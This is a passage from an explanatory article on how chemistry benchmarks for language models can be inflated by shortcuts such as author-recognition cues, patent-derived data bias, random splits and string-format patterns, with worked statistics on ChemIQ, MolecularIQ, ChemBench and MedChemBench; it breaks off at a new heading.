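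Prior knowledge sometimes made predictions worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a correlation of about 0.06 on QM7 when the prompt described the task fully, and about 0.44 when it hid all of those details. Without examples, models often gave QM7 energies with the wrong sign or on the wrong scale, so Flash may have relied on mistaken expectations about the values. A low score on a chemistry task can therefore understate what a model can learn from the data it is given.

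### Recognising who made a molecule

The next studies examined datasets by testing conventional predictive models, not language models. They are relevant to language models only where benchmarks reuse the same data, and even there they show that a clue exists without showing that a language model uses it.

Blevins and Quigley (2025), in *Clever Hans in Chemistry*, recall a meeting at which an experienced chemist looked at some compounds and said, "that's a Stuart Schreiber molecule." They wondered whether a program could also recognize a chemist from a molecule, and whether that would help it predict which molecules act on which proteins. They used ChEMBL, a public database of measurements of how molecules act on proteins, taken largely from published papers.

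1. They selected 1,815 authors with more than 30 publications and more than 600 molecules each.
2. They turned each molecule into a *fingerprint*, a list of 2,048 zeros and ones that records which small groups of atoms it contains.
3. They trained a classifier, built from many small decision trees, to predict the author from the fingerprint. Molecules with the same ring framework, or *scaffold*, all went into the same part of the data, to keep near-copies together.
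4. For each molecule, they kept the 1,815 author probabilities and discarded the fingerprint.
5. They trained a second model to predict whether the molecule is active against a given protein, using only the author probabilities and an identifier for the protein.

The classifier's first choice was right for 27% of molecules, and one of its top five choices was right for 60%. A baseline that used only how common each author was scored 0.15% with five choices. A prediction counts as correct if it names anyone on the paper, including biologists who never made a molecule, so the classifier recognises research groups more than individual chemists.

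The activity scores are averages over five random splits. AUC measures how well a model ranks active molecule-protein pairs above inactive ones. Average precision summarises how many of the pairs near the top of the ranking are active.

| Information given, besides the protein | AUC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| None (random guessing, without the protein) | 0.500 | 0.249 |
| Molecular weight | 0.517 | 0.288 |
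| Author probabilities | 0.652 | 0.399 |
| Fingerprint | 0.656 | 0.430 |
| Author probabilities and fingerprint | 0.658 | 0.415 |

The author model achieved 97% of the fingerprint model's gain over guessing when measured by AUC (0.152 of 0.156) and 83% when measured by average precision. The standard deviations across splits are about 0.065 for AUC and 0.11 for average precision, so neither gap between the models is reliable. The fingerprint model is weak, so matching it doesn't show that an author model could match the best available methods.

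The second model could have learned ordinary chemistry rather than just which groups work on which proteins, because its author probabilities come from a molecule's structure and preserve much of it. Probabilities such as 40% for one group and 30% for another describe a molecule quite precisely. Blevins and Quigley trained simple models to reconstruct individual fingerprint entries from the author probabilities, and the median AUC was about 0.9.

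A good control would be to repeat the experiment with 1,815 groups of similar molecules formed without using author information. If the probabilities of belonging to these groups predicted activity equally well, authorship would add nothing to the explanation.

### Five materials datasets

In *Clever Materials*, Jablonka (2026) applied the same idea to materials. One model predicted a property directly from chemical descriptors. Another predicted the authors, journal and year of publication from the same descriptors, and a proxy model then predicted the property using only those predicted details. Two of the five tasks concern *metal–organic frameworks*, porous crystals in which organic molecules link metal atoms.

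| Task | Entries | Direct model | Proxy model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a framework among the 10% most heat-stable? | 3,131 | 0.923 accuracy | 0.901 accuracy |
| Is a perovskite solar cell among the 10% most efficient? | 4,753 | 0.899 accuracy | 0.900 accuracy |
| Does a framework survive removal of its solvent? | 2,179 | Better than the proxy | 0.655 accuracy |
| What colour of light does an organic emitter give off? | 2,119 | Better than the proxy | Better than predicting the mean |
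| What is a battery material's capacity? | 33,701 | Better than the proxy | No better than predicting the mean |

The two closest matches are weaker evidence than they look. The task is to predict whether a material is in the top 10%, so a program that always answers "no" has an accuracy of about 0.90. Jablonka's baseline instead guesses at random and answers "yes" about 10% of the time, which gives an accuracy of about 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Both perovskite models beat that baseline, but neither beats the program that always answers "no".

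A model with an accuracy of 0.90 may still be useful. If 10 of 100 materials are top performers, and a model labels 10 as top performers but is right about only 5, it makes 10 errors. Its accuracy is 0.90, and its Cohen's kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. Always answering "no" gives the same accuracy but a kappa of 0. Jablonka warns that the effect on heat stability shrinks or disappears under other measures, and that the perovskite result also depends on the measure.

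For the light emitters, the proxy did worse than the direct model, even though a model identified the authors with 55% accuracy among the 1,000 most prolific. Recognising a material's source helps predict a property only if the property differs between sources. For battery capacity, the proxy gave no help, so the method doesn't find a clue in every dataset. Authorship is therefore unlikely to explain the direct model's score for battery capacity, but other clues, such as each group's measurement conditions, remain untested.

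### Why a matching proxy is not proof

As with clues in the wording of a question, a proxy that matches a model's score doesn't show that the model used the same information, because the model may have learned chemistry that is equally predictive. The two explanations are especially hard to separate in drug research, because chemists design molecules to be active. A laboratory that specialises in one protein will keep using the groups of atoms that bind to that protein, so those atoms both identify the laboratory and cause the activity.

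Suppose two laboratories each test 100 molecules against the same protein, and 80 are active in the first and 20 in the second. A model that only recognises the laboratory gives every molecule from the first the same high score and every molecule from the second the same low score. Across both laboratories, it ranks the active molecule higher in 64% of active-inactive pairs and ties in 32%. Ties count half, so its AUC is 0.80. Within either laboratory every pair is tied, so its AUC is 0.50. A model that has learned what makes a molecule bind should still rank the molecules correctly within each laboratory, so the within-laboratory AUC can distinguish the two models.

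Researchers could also check whether the two models fail on the same molecules, as Pacchiardi and colleagues did with keyword classifiers and language models. However, shared errors may only mean that those molecules are hard.

How much this matters depends on the use. A company that wants to rank more molecules from the same groups may be content with a model that recognises their style. Jablonka likewise distinguishes a model's predictive usefulness from evidence that it understands chemistry. Someone who wants predictions for a new kind of molecule needs that evidence, and so does anyone who cites the score to show that a model knows chemistry.

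### What patents leave out

The source of a dataset also determines which chemistry it covers. Many tests of reaction prediction use USPTO, a collection that Daniel Lowe extracted from United States patents and that is named after the patent office. Ozer, Gutowski and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking NLP for Chemistry*, point out that patents favour novel and commercially valuable reactions, so many textbook reactions are rare or missing. Common reactions in the collection occur tens of thousands of times.

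Researchers tested how well Chemformer, a language model trained on SMILES strings, not ordinary text, could predict the product of a reaction. On a standard version of the USPTO test, its first answer was right 90.9% of the time. The researchers then took 58 reaction rules that medicinal chemists consider reliable and used a program to apply them to molecules from the training data. They grouped the results by how often each type of reaction had occurred in training.

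| Occurrences in training | First answer right | Right answer in top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,000 | 8.15% | 11.04% |
| Fewer than 100 | 7.07% | 10.30% |
| Fewer than 10 | 1.09% | 1.75% |

Each group includes the ones below it. Chemformer's 90.9% score clearly did not predict its performance on these reactions. But rarity may not explain the whole drop, because Chemformer also did badly on some common reactions. Its training strings mix solvents and catalysts with the starting materials, while the rules seem to supply only starting materials, and this difference may have lowered its score. The products counted as correct also came from simplified rules rather than experiments.

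In a follow-up, the researchers trained Chemformer on 1,000 examples of one missing reaction, which forms a ring called a triazole. Accuracy rose from 0% to 97.4% on that reaction, and from 0% to 18.8% on a related reaction still absent from the training data. So the model could learn the chemistry but had lacked the examples. The 18.8% is less convincing as evidence that the model transferred an understanding of the reaction, because both reactions form the same ring and it may have learned mainly to draw that ring.

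### Splitting data by source

In a random split, a model can meet molecules from the same paper in training and in the test. A patent often lists dozens of similar reactions, with one starting material changed each time, and a random split scatters them across both parts. A *source-disjoint split* prevents this by keeping everything from one source together. A strict version for authors goes like this:

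1. Record the authors of the document behind each item.
2. Link any two documents that share an author, and treat each chain of linked documents as one cluster.
3. Put whole clusters into either the training part or the test part.
4. Train the same type of model on a random split of the same size, and compare the scores.

Co-authorship can link most of a field into a single cluster, in which case some of the connecting documents have to go.

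Bradshaw, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging reaction prediction models to generalize to novel chemistry*, measured how the choice of split affects accuracy on patent reactions. They used a model of the same general type as Chemformer and kept the amount of data constant. The model's first answer was right for 65% of reactions with a random split, 58% when they kept each document's reactions together and 55% when they kept each author's reactions together.

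Not all of the ten-point drop from 65% to 55% is due to shortcuts. Learning from similar reactions is not in itself a shortcut, since chemists do it too, and new authors may work on harder reactions. The comparison does show that a random split overstates how well the model would do on another group's chemistry. But the model kept more than four-fifths of its score when no author in the test set had contributed to its training data, which is evidence of real ability.

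Splitting the data by author doesn't guarantee that the test contains new chemistry, since different groups use the same popular reactions. To test models on new chemistry, Bradshaw and colleagues split the data by date. The training patents up to 1996 contained only one example of the Buchwald–Hartwig reaction, which chemists first reported in 1994. A model trained on those patents got 5.2% of a test set of such reactions right. Models trained on later patents, with many more examples, got over 60%.

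Such splits require records that many datasets no longer have. BLOPIG's *Predicting ADME Properties with Machine Learning* describes a dataset of drug measurements from the company Biogen. The dataset's creators tested their models on a split by date but removed the dates from the public version, so outsiders can split it only at random or by scaffold. Blevins and Quigley recommend that dataset developers keep and publish information about where their data came from.

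Only the company that trains a general-purpose language model can choose its training sources, so the nearest substitute for outside researchers is to test the model on new molecules. In *When Single Answer Is Not Enough*, Zagribelnyy, Ilin and colleagues (2026) had models propose starting materials for target molecules. They compared results on targets from a USPTO test set with results on 100 new targets absent from public reaction datasets. A program scored each proposal from 0 to 5 for how well reactions in the patent record support it. The table gives the best score from 15 attempts, averaged over the targets.

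| Model | USPTO targets | New targets | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 3.38 | 1.48 | 56% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.05 | 0.86 | 58% |
| C3LM, with reasoning | 4.27 | 1.91 | 55% |

Zagribelnyy and colleagues warn that language models may have seen the USPTO test reactions in training. That could explain some of the fall in scores, but it is unlikely to be the main cause, because C3LM's score fell by about as much as those of the other two models. The researchers trained C3LM themselves on data from which they had removed the test reactions, and the model they started from could hardly do the task.

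The new targets are probably harder, and the scoring method may also favor the USPTO targets, because it searches a database of patent reactions for precedents and the USPTO targets come from the same patents. A fairer comparison would use old and new targets that chemists had judged equally difficult, with a scoring method that doesn't depend on the patents.

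## Testing the same chemistry in a different form

A *perturbation test* changes the form of a question but keeps the chemistry the same, which avoids the problem that new molecules may be harder than old ones. A researcher can write ethanol as `OCC` instead of `CCO`, give its name instead of a string, or reword the question. The right answer stays the same, so a model that works from the chemistry should give the same answer to both versions.

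The new form lets the model use everything it has learned about chemistry, whereas a code that hides the molecule does not. The test also complements contrast sets, in which an edit changes the right answer. A model that answers "no" to every question does perfectly on a perturbation test but badly on a contrast set.

Some shortcuts still work when the same chemistry is written in a different form. Listing a molecule's atoms in another order barely changes the length of its SMILES string, so a model that estimates molecular weight from that length will still give nearly the same answer.

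### Measuring consistency

*Consistency* is the share of items on which a model gives the same answer in two forms. With more than two forms, it is the share of pairs of forms that agree, averaged over the items. If *nₐ* of an item's *k* forms produce answer *a*, the share for that item is

Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (k(k − 1))

A model that answers "yes" to three wordings of a question and "no" to a fourth has a consistency of (3 × 2 + 1 × 0) / (4 × 3) = 0.50 on that item.

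Two models can have the same accuracy and very different consistency. In this invented example, each answers 100 yes-or-no questions about molecules, once with standard SMILES strings and once with random equivalents:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right with both strings | 55 | 36 |
| Right with the standard string only | 5 | 24 |
| Right with the random string only | 5 | 24 |
| Wrong with both strings | 35 | 16 |
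| Accuracy with either string | 60% | 60% |
| Consistency | 90% | 52% |

Model B's consistency of 0.52 is what we would expect if its success with one string were independent of its success with the other (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52). Cohen's kappa between the two sets of marks is therefore 0 for model B, and (0.90 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.79 for model A.

Language models can also give different answers to the same question, so the test needs a baseline. If a model repeats its answer on 91% of questions when it is given the standard string twice, 90% consistency across different strings does not indicate a problem.

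### Different strings for the same molecule

In 2025, *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* introduced ChemIQ, a set of 816 short-answer questions that included an early test of this kind in chemistry. A program generated the questions, which range from counting carbon atoms to working out a structure from spectra. The reasoning models o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 got 50% to 57% right at their highest settings, while models that answered without reasoning got 3% to 7%. The questions offer no options to eliminate, so this gap is good evidence that reasoning helped with the chemistry itself.

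On some tasks, the researchers also replaced the standard strings with random equivalents. The largest effect was on a task that involves counting the bonds on the shortest path between two marked positions in a molecule. At its highest reasoning setting, o3-mini got 89% right with standard strings. With random strings, its accuracy fell by about 40% at every reasoning setting.

The standard strings in this task always start at one of the marked positions, which makes the path easier to read off. In the made-up example `*CCO*`, asterisks mark the two positions, and the three letters between them mean the path has four bonds. The string `C(CO*)*`, where the brackets enclose a branch, represents the same molecule, but it has no letters between its asterisks, so the same rule gives one bond instead of four.

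Another task was to match the atoms in two strings for the same molecule. With fully random strings, o3-mini got 52% right, compared with 69% when the strings started at random atoms but followed the standard rules from there. Strings of the second kind often share long runs of identical characters, so a model can match parts of them as text without working out the structure.

A third task was to write a molecule's systematic name. At its highest setting, o3-mini named 29 of 100 molecules correctly from standard strings and about as many from random ones, but only 16 from both. Average accuracy therefore hid the fact that nearly half of its successes on the standard strings depended on which string it was given or on luck. Repeating the standard strings would show how much was luck.

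Newer models have largely overcome the problem with shortest-path questions. BLOPIG's *GPT-5 achieves state-of-the-art chemical intelligence*, a post by one of ChemIQ's developers, reports that GPT-5 scored 70.2% overall without tools and made one error in 108 shortest-path questions. Random strings could have caused at most that one error.

### Counting atoms and pointing to them

Bartmann, Schimunek and colleagues (2026), in *MolecularIQ*, consider many of ChemIQ's tasks saturated. Their benchmark has 5,111 questions based on 849 molecules. A model has to count a feature, list the atoms that have it, or write a molecule that meets given conditions. RDKit, a chemistry program, computes the correct counts and lists from the structure and checks the molecules that models write, so grading needs no judge model or hand-written answer key.

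Most of the counting questions are paired with a question that asks the model to list the atoms. Guessing a count of 3 is much easier than guessing which three atoms are correct. Of the 38 open-weight models tested, GPT-OSS 120B did best, with 47.5% overall. It scored 46.8% on counting and 42.5% on listing atoms, so most of its correct counts probably came from finding the atoms. ChemDFM-R, the best of the chemistry-specialised models, scored 12.9% on counting and only 2.8% on listing. Its counts look more like guesses, although a model can also fail to list atoms because it makes mistakes in numbering them.

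Bartmann and colleagues changed the strings in two ways. They randomised the order of the atoms, and they wrote out the bonds in aromatic rings, such as the ring in benzene. The standard string for benzene is `c1ccccc1`, where lower-case letters mark aromatic atoms. The string `C1=CC=CC=C1` shows alternating single and double bonds instead, so the reader has to work out that the ring is aromatic. *MolecularIQ* gives these accuracies on counting questions:

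| Model and reasoning setting | Standard | Random order | Bonds written out | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B, high | 49.5% | 47.2% | 42.5% | 41.7% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, medium | 33.1% | 30.1% | 23.1% | 19.8% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, low | 18.6% | 18.0% | 12.0% | 14.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, high | 41.8% | 41.3% | 32.1% | 30.3% |

The researchers conclude that models rely strongly on the patterns of standard strings, but these four rows give only weak evidence about atom order. Random order lowered scores by 0.5 to 3 points, which is within the noise for each row, and the reasoning setting had a much larger effect.

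Writing out the bonds had a clearer effect, but Bartmann and colleagues point out that it also adds a reasoning step. A chemist counting aromatic atoms would also find the lower-case version quicker. The researchers chose the form at random for each molecule, so the comparison is between different molecules. Only molecules with aromatic rings can have their bonds written out this way, and those molecules may be harder.

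### Different wordings of the same question

Inae, Gunn and colleagues (2026), in *ChemDIRT*, tested 23 models on 4,484 examples of chemistry tasks, many of them in several wordings. For each reworded task, they had GPT-5 Pro write ten versions, checked that the versions meant the same thing, and used four. On ClinTox, where the task is to predict whether a compound failed clinical trials because it was toxic, Llama 3's accuracy ranged from 9.5% to 90.5% depending on the wording.

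Llama 3 probably showed no chemistry knowledge with either wording, despite the 81-point difference in its scores. The ClinTox test has 148 molecules. If 14 of them failed for toxicity, always answering "yes" would score 9.5% and always answering "no" would score 90.5%. Several other models scored exactly 9.5% or exactly 90.5% with all four wordings. Llama 3 probably gave one constant answer to one wording and the opposite answer to another, which would mean a kappa of 0 both times.

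Gemma 2 had the same accuracy with every wording on all four of the benchmark's yes-or-no property tasks. Its scores are consistent with always answering "no", so the lack of variation is not evidence of chemical ability. ChemDFM-R averaged 90.9% on ClinTox with almost no variation, barely above the 90.5% for always answering "no". It beat the best constant answer by more on a test of whether compounds pass from the blood into the brain, scoring 84.1% against 77.0%.

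The ClinTox score of a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, also varied, from 23.6% to 89.9%. But the test left little room for reasoning, because it limited answers to 128 tokens, or 256 for models that write out their reasoning. Under these limits, Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 13% on counting carbon atoms, a task on which GPT-5 was almost perfect in ChemIQ. The token limit is probably the main reason for this gap, although the molecules also differ and half of the ChemDIRT prompts gave names instead of strings. These results are weak evidence about how models perform when they have room to work out an answer.

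Whether names or strings worked better varied by model. Kale-Chem, a chemistry model, was 27 points more accurate with names when deciding whether two representations denoted the same molecule. Llama 2 was 13 points more accurate with strings when comparing molecules for similarity, but its accuracy on that task averaged about 50%, so it may have been guessing with both forms.

### Knowing the chemistry and writing the string

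Models' scores also depend on the form of the answer. *ChemInsight* (Hu, Zou et al., 2026) tested ten models on 203 difficult questions without answer options, mostly in organic chemistry. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 27.8%, while human experts scored 36.3%. Some questions require an answer in words, some a chemical formula and some a SMILES string. Differences on the SMILES questions accounted for about 82% of the variance in the models' total scores.

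Part of that figure comes from how the test awards marks. Questions that involve generating a structure carry 172 of the 262 points, so they would account for about two-thirds of the variance even if the gaps between models were equally wide on every kind of question.

The form of the answer affected the ranking. GPT-5 did better than Gemini 3 Pro on questions about how structure determines properties (45.0% against 39.6%) and on predicting which of several possible products forms (36.0% against 29.1%). But it scored only 7.8% on generating structures, against Gemini 3 Pro's 20.2%, and its total of 21.5% was also lower than Gemini 3 Pro's. Someone who read only the totals might conclude that GPT-5 was worse at all three skills.

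A low score on generating structures can mean that the model couldn't work out the product or couldn't write it down. To separate the two, Hu and colleagues added 50 simple questions that each test one skill. Given a compound's common name, models wrote a correct SMILES string 29% to 57% of the time. The grading program accepts any valid string for the right molecule, so unusual spelling doesn't explain the errors. Reasoning models answered about 90% of the questions on properties correctly. So writing SMILES was itself a problem, at least for these models, which date from 2025 or earlier.

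### Whether an item needs its structure

A perturbation test is informative only if the model can't answer the question without the part that changes. If a question can be answered without its molecule, redrawing the molecule will make no difference. In *ChemExplain*, Chen, Baker and colleagues (2026) checked this for 1,180 multiple-choice questions based on published papers. Each question shows a picture of a molecule or reaction, describes an observed effect and offers four explanations, each involving a different feature of the picture.

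The researchers removed the picture from 600 of the questions and left the text unchanged:

| Model | With the picture | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77.0% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.0% | 20.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.5% | 24.5% |

This is strong evidence that these models needed the structure. Chen and colleagues also say the scores without the picture fall below the 25% expected from guessing, but their scoring rule can lower that baseline. Each model answered three times, and an item counted as correct only if at least two answers were right. Independent guesses would score 3 × (1/4)² × (3/4) + (1/4)³ ≈ 16% on average, while repeating the same guess would score 25%. The text could therefore still contain weak clues, and a classifier trained on the options might find more.

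Chen and colleagues kept the structures as pictures because converting them to SMILES would have lost many. In a sample of 100 papers, automatic conversion discarded 68.5% of the structures, especially large rings and crowded molecules. A SMILES version of the benchmark would therefore have had simpler chemistry as well as a different notation.

### A hundred options instead of four

Another change is to keep the right answer and add more wrong ones. Lee and Son (2026) did this with Korean spelling in *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*. A model had to find the one misspelled sentence among 4, 10, 20, 50 or 100. They used the same 30 misspelled sentences throughout and ran 1,000 trials for each combination of misspelled sentence and number of options, with randomly chosen distractors in random order.

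To compare the scores, they corrected accuracy for chance with the same formula as Cohen's kappa, then calculated a *Bubble Index*, the share of the corrected score that a model loses when the number of options rises from 4 to 100. HyperCLOVA X Think's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 21.2% when the distractors came from the full range of difficulty. Its corrected scores were 0.901 and 0.204, so its index is 1 − 0.204/0.901 = 0.77. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 98.8% to 85.7%, for an index of 0.13. With easier distractors, EXAONE 4.0's accuracy fell from 99.8% to 71.4%.

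Lee and Son see such falls as a sign that shortcuts can sustain near-perfect scores with few options. But accuracy would fall without any shortcut. Suppose a model rates how wrong each sentence looks and picks the worst. If the misspelled sentence beats each distractor with probability *q*, independently of the others, the model's accuracy with *N* options is

q^(N − 1)

An accuracy of 99% with four options then becomes 0.99^(99/3) = 72% with 100 options, while 99.9% becomes 97%. Near-perfect scores on four-option tests can therefore hide a large difference in error rates.

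Real scores should fall less than the formula predicts, because some misspellings are easier to spot than others, and they mostly did. The only large exception was EXAONE 4.0 with the easier distractors, which scored 71% when the formula predicts 95%. More competition between options can't explain that fall, so the longer prompt or the position of the answer may have mattered.

Lee and Son tested the effect of prompt length by adding thousands of tokens of irrelevant text without adding options. This made little difference to most models, but HyperCLOVA X Think's accuracy with 100 easier options varied by 47 points depending on the added text, and EXAONE 4.0's by 19. With the full range of distractors, HyperCLOVA X Think also favored early positions, picking one of the first ten sentences in well over half of the trials, although the misspelled sentence was among them in only about a tenth.

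A chemistry version could ask which of 100 molecules contains a nitro group. RDKit could check every distractor, so nobody would have to write 99 plausible wrong answers by hand.

### Telling a shortcut from a harder form

When accuracy falls, the model may have lost a shortcut, or the new form may be harder to read. Chemists would also take longer to read `C(CO*)*` than `*CCO*`, even though they know that both represent the same molecule. Timing chemists on both versions would show how much harder the new form is for people, but it may still be easy for a model.

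A more direct control is to ask the model, in a separate prompt, to translate the new string into the standard one. If it can't, it probably had trouble reading the string. If it translates the string correctly but still gets the chemistry question wrong, trouble reading the string is unlikely to fully explain the error.

Researchers can also make the form harder while leaving the suspected clue in place. In the shortest-path task, they could randomise the order of the atoms but always start at a marked position. If accuracy stayed high, the starting point would explain most of the original fall. If accuracy fell as far as before, the unfamiliar order would be the more likely cause. In the spelling test, the irrelevant text served the same purpose for prompt length.

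o3-mini's score fell by about the same amount at every reasoning setting. This fits either explanation, because extra reasoning should help a model read a difficult string, but it can also let the model abandon a rule of thumb and work out the structure.

The most telling control is to check which wrong answers the model gives. When Pfungst withheld his cue until the fourteenth tap, Hans tapped 14 times, as the cue predicted. A model that counts letters between the asterisks should likewise answer 1 for `C(CO*)*`, while a model that misreads the string could give various wrong numbers. ChemIQ's questions and the models' responses are public, so anyone could compare the wrong answers on random strings with those that letter counting predicts.

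## What a reported chemistry score does and does not show

The claim that language models outperform chemists is based largely on ChemBench, a large, mostly multiple-choice benchmark published in *Nature Chemistry* in 2025. Chemistry World's *Large language models are better than humans at answering chemistry questions*, a news report on an earlier preprint, says that the models outperformed human chemists in every topic area but could not reliably apply chemical reasoning or judge their own answers. Both findings can be true, because some questions can be answered without reasoning and chemists do much more than answer questions.

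### What the comparison with chemists measured

*Behind the ChemBench Paper*, an account by the leader of the group that built the benchmark, explains why ChemBench has a human baseline. The group had collected chemistry questions and run models on them, but could not tell whether 20%, 50% or 80% was a good score, so they invited colleagues to take the test. The questions stored molecules as SMILES strings, which most chemists find hard to read, so the group built a website that drew the molecules. Unfamiliar notation is therefore unlikely to explain why the chemists scored lower.

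The account's claim is a little narrower than the headline. Leading models did better than people on significant portions of the benchmark, and many beat the chemistry PhD students in the study. The human participants were colleagues who accepted an invitation, not a random sample of chemists, so the result is weak evidence of how models compare with, for example, industrial chemists with twenty years of experience.

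A model can also outscore the average chemist in every topic without outscoring the specialists in any of them. Suppose an organic chemist, an analytical chemist and a polymer chemist each score 80% in their own field and 40% in the other two. Their average in each field is 53%. A model that scores 60% in every field beats that average and each chemist's total, but the specialist a laboratory would consult in each field still scores 20 points higher than the model.

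*Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* says that multiple-choice questions can test general knowledge, but that test-takers can often solve them by elimination. Comparing models with chemists partly addresses this problem, because chemists can eliminate options too. If a clue in the options helps models and chemists equally, it raises both scores and leaves the gap between them about the same. The gap would widen if models used clues that people miss, such as how often an option appears in Wikipedia.

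The group leader suggests that since a student who did twice as well as everyone else on exams would be worth recruiting, perhaps chemists should be as keen to use these models. He or she also argues that chemists should rethink what their exams test if models do so well on them. The second point weakens the first. Exams are a reasonable guide to a student's ability because students who learn the theory usually learn to plan a synthesis and interpret a failed reaction in the same course. A model can learn the exam material without learning those skills, so the same score may predict much less about its other abilities.

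### How the mix of questions shapes a total

A model's total score on a benchmark depends on how many questions the benchmark has on each topic. In this invented example, two models take two tests of 100 questions each. One test has 80 questions on chemical safety and 20 on interpreting spectra, and the other has the reverse.

| | Safety | Spectra | Total, mostly safety | Total, mostly spectra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
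| Model A | 80% | 30% | 70% | 40% |
| Model B | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Either model can come out ahead depending on how the topics are weighted, even though neither model's ability in chemistry has changed. Equal weights put model B ahead by 60% to 55%, but that choice also needs justification. ChemBench's developers had everyone in the research group collect and review questions daily, so its mix of topics probably partly reflects the contributors' interests and which questions were easy to find.

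If the models really beat the chemists' average in every topic, changing the proportions of those topics on the test could change the size of their lead but not reverse it.

A newer chemistry benchmark shows how much a total can hide. OpenAI released MedChemBench on 20 November 2026, and OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* presents it as a test of reading molecular structures, interpreting experiments and choosing compounds to test next. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's MedChemBench Tests Whether AI Can Really Reason Through Drug Discovery*, reports that its 99 problems come from 117 published papers and patents. Most recreate a point at which a research team had a target, some compounds and some results, and had to decide what to do. These are the scores of the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra:

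| Part of the test | Share of available credit |
|---|---|
| Assembling molecular structures | 95.4% |
| Ranking and selecting compounds | 50.4% |
| Predicting properties | 47.0% |
| Total, including scientific explanations | 84.5% |

The total is much closer to the structure score than to the other two, which limits how much weight those two can have. Let *w* be the share of all credit that comes from selection and prediction together. Astra earned at most 50.4% of that credit, and at most 100% of the rest. If the total is simply credit earned divided by credit available, then

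84.5 ≤ 50.4*w* + 100(1 − *w*)

which gives *w* ≤ 15.5 / 49.6 = 31%. With equal weights for the four parts, the total could not have exceeded 73%, even with perfect explanations. Yet the largest category of problems, with 48 of the 99, is called integrated lead selection. Many of those problems must therefore give much of their credit for something other than the selection.

### What MedChemBench adds

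The structure score is good evidence of real ability. In one problem, described in IT之家's *OpenAI推出MedChemBench基准，评估AI辅助药物研发能力* (2026), a model had to join a central structure to two side groups while preserving a ring of 18 atoms. There were no options to eliminate, and vague familiarity with the molecule would not be enough to get the ring size right. GPT-6 Astra was right in all ten attempts. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed all ten, building a ring with only 15 atoms, and GPT-5.6 Luna split the molecule into two unconnected pieces.

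Another problem involves PRMT5, a protein that cancer researchers try to block. Models had to predict how strongly three related compounds block it inside cells, how easily they cross cell barriers and how fast liver enzymes break them down. In the results, which the problem didn't include, compound 23 blocked PRMT5 at a lower concentration, while compound 24 crossed the barriers more easily and broke down more slowly. A chemist has to weigh these advantages against each other, which takes more than knowing the structures perfectly.

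OpenAI cannot rule out that the models saw the source papers in training. But if they had remembered the papers in detail, they should have predicted published values well, and Astra scored lowest on that part. Detailed recall therefore probably does not explain most of the total score, though it could have helped with particular structures.

A score of 50% on ranking and selection is harder to judge. Guessing would average 50% on choices between two compounds, but 50% would be quite good on choices among ten. People also find measured properties hard to predict, so experienced medicinal chemists would have to attempt the same problems, without seeing the results, to show how far the model falls short.

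With only 99 problems, small differences in the total mean little. If each problem counts equally, the standard error can be as high as 3.6 percentage points. Astra's lead of 1.2 points over GPT-6 Astra could easily be noise, but its lead of 26 points over GPT-5.6 Sol is too large to be explained that way.

### How many right answers a shortcut cannot explain

A reader who knows a model's total and a shortcut's total can calculate the least number of right answers that the shortcut fails to explain. Let *A* be the model's accuracy and *s* the accuracy of a shortcut classifier on the same items. The model's right answers fall into two groups:

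*A* = (both right) + (model right, classifier wrong)

The items that both get right cannot outnumber the items that the classifier gets right, so "both right" is at most *s*. It follows that

(model right, classifier wrong) ≥ *A* − *s*

On these items the clue points to a wrong option. A model that relied on the clue alone would have got them wrong.

It is often more useful to ask how well the model does on the items where the classifier fails. These make up 1 − *s* of the test, so the model's accuracy on them is at least

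(*A* − *s*) / (1 − *s*)

This is Cohen's kappa with the shortcut's score in place of chance level.

On MMLU-Pro, Chandak and colleagues' small model was given only the answer options and scored 41% with training and 23% with only a prompt. Balepur and colleagues' ten models were also given the questions and averaged 63%. The table also includes a hypothetical stronger model that scores 90%.

| Model's accuracy | Shortcut's accuracy | Minimum right where the shortcut fails, as a share of all items | Minimum accuracy on the items where the shortcut fails |
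|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | 41% (trained) | 22% | 37% |
| 63% | 23% (prompted) | 40% | 52% |
| 90% | 41% (trained) | 49% | 83% |
| 90% | 23% (prompted) | 67% | 87% |

So a model that scores 90% must do well even on questions with misleading options, and this shortcut cannot be the main source of its score. The figures are approximate because Chandak and colleagues scored the classifier only on items held out from its training.

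As with choices-only accuracy, subtracting the trained classifier's score from the model's doesn't give a corrected score. The classifier fails on 59% of the test, so for the model that scored 90%, the questions that only the model got right make up between 49% and 59% of the test. If the model's successes were unrelated to the classifier's, the figure would be 0.90 × 0.59 = 53%. Anyone who has the item-by-item results can count these questions directly.

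The bound depends heavily on the choice of *s*. Using the trained classifier's 41% probably makes the bound too cautious, but the bound covers only the clues that this classifier found. It also does not account for contamination, since a model that has memorised the answer key will get items right whether or not the options are misleading.

To cover several clues at once, a researcher should train a single classifier on all of them, so that it gives only one answer per item. Subtracting the shortcuts one after another can remove too much. On a ten-option test with balanced answers, "always pick A" scores 10%, and so does the same rule for each of the other nine letters. Together, the ten rules get every item right, so subtracting them all would leave nothing of any model's score, even though no test-taker could know which rule to follow on which item.

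ChemBench has no published classifier score, so there is no value of *s* to subtract from a model's score. This matters less when the model's score is high. If a classifier scored 45%, a model that scored 60% might have correctly answered as few as 15% of all items without the shortcut being enough to get them right, while for a model that scored 90% that share would be at least 45%.

### When the answer key is wrong

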